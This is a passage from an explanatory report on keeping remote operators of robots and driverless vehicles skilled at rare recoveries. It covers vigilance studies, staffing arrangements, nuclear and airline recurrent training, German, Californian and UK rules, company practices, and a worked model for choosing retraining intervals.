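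On the first day, accuracy in the quiet condition was about 92 per cent in the first 15 minutes and 88 per cent in the next 15, then stayed at roughly 80 per cent. In the busy condition it averaged about 91 per cent and did not fall significantly. These results are weaker evidence for keeping operators busy than they appear, because accuracy declined in the busy condition too on the second day, and the researchers found the first day's decline in the quiet condition only when they tested the two conditions separately. Their account of speed is also unreliable. They write that soldiers responded more slowly when events were few, but the averages they print are 1.05 seconds for the quiet condition and 1.45 for the busy one.

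On the second day, one group of soldiers also steered the drone's camera by hand to keep it on a target, another had five minutes of bright blue-green light before each two-hour block, and a third had neither. The researchers could not show that either measure helped. The pandemic had cut the study short, leaving two groups of five and one of ten, so they could have detected only a very large benefit.

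The camera task also required continuous control, so a soldier who turned to the map had to neglect the camera. A fallback operator's side task should be easy to interrupt. An operator stocking a shelf by remote control, for example, can safely pause between cans. Even the Army's quiet condition was busy for remote operation, with as many events in 13 minutes as a Manila operator has takeovers in a shift.

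### Side tasks, rotation and a reserved operator

How well routine driving combines with fallback duty depends largely on whether the operator can interrupt the driving. Suppose an operator spends half his shift on five-minute recoveries and must finish each one before starting another task. An emergency has a one-in-two chance of arriving during a recovery, and the average delay is then two and a half minutes. If he can leave the recovery at once, the only delay is the time he takes to switch. Telexistence's dropped-can recoveries would be easy to interrupt. A household session would be harder, because an expert cannot abandon a robot that is holding a glass bowl over a stone floor unless the robot can put the bowl down automatically.

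Recording demonstrations for training the software may be the best side task, since the robot can stand in a laboratory and no customer is waiting. AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* reports that reviewers rejected 91 of 183 recordings of a Telexistence robot picking up blocks, for faults such as an idle robot or a block of the wrong colour. A company that already grades its recordings could show operators their grades as feedback, though practice with coloured blocks is even less like handling a hard failure than practice with cans is.

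A second approach is to rotate people between a monitoring desk and a driving desk. Kelley and colleagues suggest switching tasks at set intervals, because accuracy in their study fell within half an hour. By their first-day figures, a soldier who watched for two hours averaged about 82 per cent accuracy, while one who was fresh every half-hour would average 90. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Helton and Russell found that a change of activity helps less than rest does, and driving a robot in a headset is not restful.

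Each change of desk also brings in someone who has not been following the robots. If the two people overlap for five minutes in every half-hour, the desk needs about a sixth more staff time. But the rotation gives everyone some practice at both noticing problems and handling the controls. Moving people from one headset desk to another would relieve boredom but not eye strain, so the rota should alternate headset work with work at an ordinary screen.

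The third approach is to keep one operator free for emergencies. This operator responds fastest because he has no other task to interrupt, but he also has the dullest job and gets the least practice. Companies can limit both problems by having all operators take turns in the role, for half an hour or an hour at a time.

A large service can keep a reserve at little cost, but a small one would lose much of its capacity. In Manila, the reserve would occupy one of about 12 desks. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* (2025) gives the operators' pay as $250 to $315 a month, so the five people needed to staff that desk day and night would earn at most about $1,600 a month in total. A service with ten operators could staff only two desks around the clock, so a reserve would take half its capacity.

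The large service may have less need for a reserved operator. If 12 operators could each take any robot, and each was busy half the time independently of the others, all 12 would be busy at once only about one moment in 4,000, so someone would nearly always be free to take an emergency. The calculation fails when many robots need help for the same reason, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut, but one reserved operator would not be enough then either.

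The best workable arrangement is probably a pool of operators who do work they can interrupt and take short turns on reserve for emergencies that cannot wait for someone to switch tasks. This would keep the operators awake and used to the controls. They would still need to practice difficult recoveries separately, because none of these arrangements makes those recoveries more frequent.

### When the robots learn the routine work

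This arrangement depends on a supply of routine work, which both companies are trying to eliminate. Telexistence is giving its recordings of teleoperation to Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains robot software on them. The stated aim is to fully automate the recoveries that operators now do. 1X also wants NEO to eventually do every chore on its own. It has a financial reason to hurry, since at a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, 25 hours of an expert's time would cost as much as a customer's monthly subscription.

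Software learns best from plentiful examples, so it will probably learn to handle the common recoveries first, while people still handle the unusual ones. The table shows how this could affect the operators of a fleet of 300 robots. It starts with 12 operators who each handle 50 takeovers per shift, and assumes that one takeover in 50 is hard.

| State of the software | Operators on shift | Easy takeovers per operator | Hard takeovers per operator |
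|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 12 | 49 | 1 |
| Handles 95% of easy cases | 12 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Handles 95% of easy cases | 1 | 29 | 12 |
| Also handles 95% of everything left | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the operators have as many hard cases as before but have lost nearly all the easy driving that kept them occupied and familiar with the controls. The company can restore the workload by cutting eleven of the twelve operators, as in the third row. The remaining operator gets far more practice at hard cases than anyone had before, but has no colleague to help when two arrive at once. After the next improvement, he takes over about twice in eight hours. The company cannot cut below one operator, so it can restore his workload only by adding robots.

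New tasks can replace the old ones for a time. According to AWS, Telexistence is developing humanoid robots that scan goods, pack bags and pick from shelves, and is teaching them by teleoperation. The company hopes to have a humanoid in Seven-Eleven's Japanese stores by 2029 (Telexistence, 2025). Progress may also be slow. When Telexistence tested a new kind of model on a simulated block-picking task, the best version succeeded 45 per cent of the time. A version trained on real recordings never succeeded in the simulator, largely because the simulated robot did not match the real one. Manila's operators may therefore have plenty to do for several years, but some of their work could shift from rescuing robots in shops to teaching new ones in a laboratory.

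Once the supply runs out, a company could keep some routine driving by having operators manually do a few recoveries that the software could have done. Two a shift would take each operator ten minutes at most. This would keep operators familiar with the controls, which was also the aim of Bainbridge's short period of manual control in every shift, but the company would be paying for work that was no longer necessary.

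## Nuclear control rooms and remote-driving rules: licences and recurrent training

A company whose robots rarely need help is unlikely to keep paying for its operators to practise unless a regulator requires it. US nuclear regulation requires reactor operators to practise for several kinds of accident every year, even though they may never face a serious one. This is recurrent training, which is repeated at set intervals to keep a qualified person's skills current. The rules for remote vehicle operators are much looser.

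### The reactor operator's licence

Anyone who operates the controls of an American power reactor, or directs those who do, needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rules are in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), part of the online edition of the US federal code, current to July 2026.

Before applying, a trainee must carry out at least five significant control operations that affect the reactor's power or its chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator. The applicant then takes a written examination on a sample of subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and an operating test that combines a walk through the plant with exercises, usually on a simulator. Someone who fails can reapply after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. The licence covers one facility and expires after six years,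 or earlier if the operator leaves the job.

To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, which is about a ninth of full-time hours. Falling short does not cancel the licence. According to eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, the operator can return to duty after 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant and the required shift handovers. The employer must also certify that the operator's qualifications are still valid.

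An operator can meet this quarterly minimum and still go five and a half months without a shift, by working only the first week of January and the last week of June. Quiet shifts count in full, so the minimum keeps operators familiar with the plant but gives them no practice at handling accidents.

Operators get that practice through requalification, a training programme that lasts up to two years and then repeats. They must pass a written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. The regulation lists 27 operations and faults to practise, 12 every year and 15 every two years, except any that don't apply to the plant's design. The table gives some examples.

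| Every year | Every two years |
|---|---|
| Starting up and shutting down the reactor | Control rod in the wrong position |
| Loss of coolant | Break in a main steam line |
| Loss of electrical power | Failure of a nuclear instrument |
| Loss of the water supply to the steam generators | Fault in an automatic system that affects the chain reaction |

Operators can use a simulator to practise any task they do not perform at the plant. The last two faults in the right-hand column resemble the problems Bainbridge described, because the operator must recognise that an instrument or an automatic controller is wrong.

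A plant can replace this list with its own programme if the NRC approves it. The programme must be based on an analysis of the operators' jobs, and the training must be revised according to how people perform at work. Operators must still take the written examination and the yearly test.

An operator who fails a requalification examination or test may have to complete extra training, and prove they have done so, before returning to licensed duties. The NRC renews a licence only if the operator has passed these examinations and tests. A long absence or a bad result has consequences even if nothing has gone wrong at the plant.

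### Airline pilots and the evidence for both systems

Airlines also combine a minimum of recent practice with regular tests. Under US rules, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or a suitable simulator. A pilot who has not done so must make three of each under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Because the 90 days are counted back from each flight, pilots cannot lengthen the gap between practice sessions as reactor operators can.

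Captains also have a simulator session about every six months. At least one a year is a proficiency test, and the other can be a training course. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do.

Researchers cannot easily show how much either system improves performance. All operators of US power reactors work under the same rules, so there is no comparison group. Strauch's review could not separate the effect of training from that of better equipment, procedures and oversight.

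The airline studies suggest that meeting the minimum is not enough. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who had averaged 3.5 landings in the previous 30 days, a rate of more than ten in 90 days. That is over three times the minimum, which is the same in Europe as in the US. Long-haul pilots still flew less accurately than short-haul ones. Casner's pilots flew for US airlines and so had to pass these checks, but almost all mishandled the false airspeed readings. They took part before the 2019 training requirement, so their results do not show whether that requirement works.

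Pilots might do worse without the checks, so these results do not show that the checks are useless. Research on skill decay also supports the principle behind them, since people who practised during a break lost accuracy more slowly. A regulator that copied either system for remote operators would have good reason to expect some benefit, but no measurement of its size.

### Germany

Germany has separate rules for remote driving and for supervising automated vehicles. The transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) regulates remote driving through its *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. Until the end of 2026, companies can also operate under individual exemptions.

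A remote driver must be at least 21, work for the company that keeps the vehicle, and have held an ordinary driving licence of the right class for three years. There is no separate state licence for remote driving. The company provides the training, which must cover 11 topics, including taking over and handing back control, compensating for communication delay, faults in the video link, motion sickness from screens, and the effects of workload on safety. Trainees must also learn to drive in the kinds of traffic, light and weather they will meet at work. The ordinance does not list emergencies they must rehearse.

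The company must then check regularly that each driver can still act safely, by accompanying or recording drives or by using a simulator. It must retrain drivers when the technology or the operation changes, and must not use a driver who has not shown the necessary competence. The ordinance sets no interval for these checks and no minimum amount of recent driving. It is much more exact about equipment. For example, if the combined delay of picture and controls exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver must slow down by a specified amount.

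The missing minimum matters little for someone who drives remotely all day, as Vay's drivers do, but more for an operator who takes the wheel only when automation fails. That operator could go a year without driving remotely and remain qualified, as long as the company's checks, however infrequent, found no problem.

The ordinance may eventually produce better evidence, because each company must commission independent research on how remote driving affects traffic safety and the drivers themselves, and on whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. Each final report is due 36 months after the vehicle is registered, so the earliest should appear around the end of 2028. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr could use the results before the ordinance expires, if the researchers measure how drivers perform after a break.

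An earlier law covers the supervision of automated vehicles. The ministry's draft remote-driving rules, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), date that law to 28 July 2021 and its detailed ordinance to 1 July 2022. The law and ordinance created the role of technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch off its automation. This is remote assistance, and the supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The 2022 ordinance generally required a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. A degree may help a supervisor understand the vehicle, but it stays valid no matter how long it has been since the supervisor last handled a difficult request.

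### California

California updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. In a background paper, the California State Assembly (2026) calls this the most significant change since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The Department of Motor Vehicles now sets licensing and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

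The law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a remote driver needs a dedicated permit, but a remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence. The DMV had originally proposed permits for both. Companies objected that the proposal described the two roles differently from the industry's own standards. The DMV then adopted the definitions of SAE International, an engineering standards body, as its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains.

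The department had made a similar concession in a 2018 document, when it dropped a proposed requirement that remote operators complete the same training as test drivers (California DMV, 2018). Under the rule that followed, the manufacturer ran its own programme and certified that each remote operator had completed enough training to do the job safely (California Code of Regulations). The manufacturer therefore decided which rare failures its operators should rehearse.

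An assistant's driving licence is also a poor guide to recent practice. It stays valid even if the assistant has not answered a request for a year, or has answered thousands but never one about a downed power line. Only the training standards can deal with that, by requiring companies to train assistants on rare cases repeatedly.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts most of the responsibility on organisations. A vehicle that can complete a journey with nobody on board ready to drive will need a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", normally a company, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act sets no minimum practice or retraining interval for the individuals who do this work, and leaves the details of licensing to later regulations.

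In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilot services from spring 2026 and put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full licensing system was still in preparation in October 2026. Remote driving is a separate issue, and in 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit it on public roads when nobody in the vehicle could take over, unless a company had special permission.

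Licensing the company could work well if the regulator also checks how the company keeps its staff's skills up. The NRC licenses individual operators and approves the plant's training programme. A British regulator could require companies to submit a similar programme and to report how well staff repeat a rare recovery after several months.

### What the companies do

In the United States, much of the recurrent training still depends on company policy. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that operators' qualifications varied significantly among the seven companies he had written to. In March, he said he was working on legislation to set standards for them.

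Waymo's letter to Markey describes the most specific arrangement. Agents attend lectures, watch experienced colleagues, practise on recordings of real events and then work under supervision. They must pass a certification test for each type of request before answering live ones. They retrain and recertify every six months. An agent who loses certification for a mistake must complete remedial training before answering live requests again.

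The other companies gave more detail about initial training than about keeping skills current. Motional's letter describes a programme of about 60 days, with classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and closely supervised work. May Mobility starts with a course of several days and simulations. Trainees who pass then help real vehicles under supervision, first on private roads and later on public ones. Both companies continue training after that, but neither gave a deadline for operators to requalify.

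Some companies retrain in response to an event. After an agent handles a request badly, May Mobility counsels the agent individually and turns the request into a simulation. Tesla audits a random sample of its operators' work and takes an operator off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in knowledge. Zoox gives extra training when it updates its tools or extends its service area. Aurora investigates why an operator made an error and may change its software or procedures rather than retrain the operator.

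Retraining operators only after they make mistakes works poorly for rare tasks, however, because an operator who never has to do a task makes no mistakes that would show a need for training. Training at fixed intervals avoids this problem.

In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for remote assistance that covers training and how to respond to events that trigger a request. TÜV SÜD used it in a 2025 audit of Waymo, which examined the company's training and the agents' role. Waymo says it passed and that, to its knowledge, no other company had undergone such an audit.

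The audit is good evidence that Waymo had a proper training system and followed it. It is weaker evidence of how well agents handle rare cases, because Waymo has not published how many pass recertification or how they do on their first attempt. In January 2026, after the audit, an agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. One error does not discredit a training system, but a published pass rate would help outsiders judge whether it was unusual.

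The table compares the main requirements. The last row describes a company's policy, which the company can change.

| | Minimum recent practice | Regular check | Rare failures | After a lapse in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operator | 56 or 60 hours on shift per quarter | Operating test every year | From a list or an approved programme | 40 supervised hours |
| US airline captain | 3 take-offs and landings in 90 days | Simulator about every six months | Includes engine failure | 3 supervised take-offs and landings |
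| German remote driver | None | "Regular", with no interval | No list | No automatic effect |
| Waymo agent | None published | Recertification every six months | Uses recorded events | No published rule |

### How to choose a retraining interval

Six months is a plausible interval between training sessions, but whether it is short enough depends on how well operators perform at the end of training, how quickly they lose their skills, and how badly they can perform before they become unsafe.

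Suppose a company scores operators on a simulated recovery and sets a minimum safe score. Let M be the distance between the average score at the end of training and that minimum, in standard deviations. In Tatel's analysis of skill decay, average accuracy after T months without practice had fallen by about 0.25 + 0.08T. The average operator therefore reaches the minimum when

T = (M − 0.25) ÷ 0.08

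If M is 2, this takes about 22 months. But by then half the operators are below the minimum. If scores follow a bell curve whose spread stays the same, nine in ten operators are above the minimum only while the average is at least 1.28 standard deviations above it. The interval is then

T = (M − 1.53) ÷ 0.08

With M at 2, that is about six months.

| Average score above the minimum after training (M) | Operators above the minimum after training | Until the average operator reaches it | Until one in ten is below it |
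|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 9 months | Already below |
| 1.5 | 93% | 16 months | Almost at once |
| 2.0 | 98% | 22 months | 6 months |
| 2.5 | 99% | 28 months | 12 months |

A company whose standard considered only its average operator would retrain people more than a year too late. In the table, raising the average by half a standard deviation through more thorough initial training allows about six more months between sessions. If a company's operators match the first two rows, no retraining schedule will meet the standard, and the company has to train them better or make the task easier.

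These intervals are only a starting point, because the decay rate behind them comes from many different tasks. The six-month interval becomes 12 months if the skill fades half as fast, and three months if it fades twice as fast. Cognitive skills seem to fade faster than physical ones, so operators should probably practise diagnosis more often than steering.

The company can correct its estimate by recording how operators do on their first attempt after gaps of different lengths. It should not lengthen the interval too quickly after a few good results. If 20 operators return after six months and all pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

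A training rule could also count real interventions as practice, as airlines count real landings. In the earlier example of a robot fleet, each operator had an average of four hard interventions a year. If these arrive at random, about 14 per cent of operators will have had none in the past six months, and only they would need an extra session. If the robots become ten times more reliable, the figure rises to 82 per cent. The rule therefore requires few extra sessions while the robots fail often, and automatically requires more as they improve. It should count each kind of intervention separately, because freeing a jammed arm does not give an operator practice at moving a taxi out of a junction.

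### Objections to licences and recurrent training

Companies object to the regulatory burden. An entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister des Bundestages, 2026) welcomes remote driving as a chance to lead in the technology, but criticises the draft ordinance's "excessive" bureaucratic demands, which it expects would keep haulage firms from using remote driving. It objects to the draft as a whole, not to retraining in particular.

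Retraining need not take much time. For an operator who works 220 eight-hour shifts a year, two four-hour simulator sessions would take up less than half of one per cent of working time. Instructors and simulators add to the cost, which would be higher per operator at a company with only ten of them. Small companies could share a training centre. The nuclear rules already let an outside organisation run requalification if the NRC approves its programme.

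A more serious objection is that operators may memorise the exercises without acquiring the skill. The NRC's list of faults is public, and an operator who has rehearsed a loss of coolant every year may recognise the exercise within seconds. Practice with puzzling instruments did not help Casner's pilots, for example. The NRC protects the content of its examinations and draws each test from a wider set of tasks, but the tests still include only faults that someone has imagined.

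A company can reduce the problem by varying the cause of a familiar symptom, combining two faults, or giving a false reading. Planted help requests can test judgement between sessions, when the operator is not expecting an exercise. These methods do not guarantee that the skill will carry over to a new situation. Scripts are still useful for emergencies that a company can foresee, such as a taxi blocking a fire engine, because those need a quick and correct routine.

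Vehicle software changes faster than most reactors, so an exercise can be out of date before the operator repeats it. A recording from last year may show a screen that no longer exists, or a problem that the vehicle now solves by itself. For nuclear plants, the US rules in the eCFR require operators to know about design changes and companies to correct simulators that no longer match the plant. Germany's rule on retraining after technical changes and Zoox's extra sessions partly address the same problem.

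Operators need periodic training as well as training after each change, because an update can make a recovery so rare that they forget how to do it, even if the controls stay the same. With each software release, the company should therefore check which tasks have become rarer as well as which buttons have moved. It can drop an exercise once operators can no longer face the task, but not just because the task is rare.

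Companies also argue that an assistant is not a driver and should not need a driver's qualifications. They have a point, because a test of steering and parking does little to measure how well someone can interpret a street through a camera. Making Waymo's ordinary agents practise remote driving would be wasteful, because they cannot drive the cars remotely.

A remote assistant can cause a vehicle to do something dangerous, as the school bus incident in Austin showed. The nuclear rules require a licence for senior operators who direct others as well as for those who work the controls, and senior operators get credit in requalification for directing an exercise as well as for carrying it out. An assistant's qualification could likewise cover the decisions he makes, such as whether a bus is loading or a flooded road is passable. Waymo's certificates for each type of request already work this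 way. A regulator could make them compulsory, set a maximum gap between uses of each one, and require companies to publish how many assistants pass when retested.
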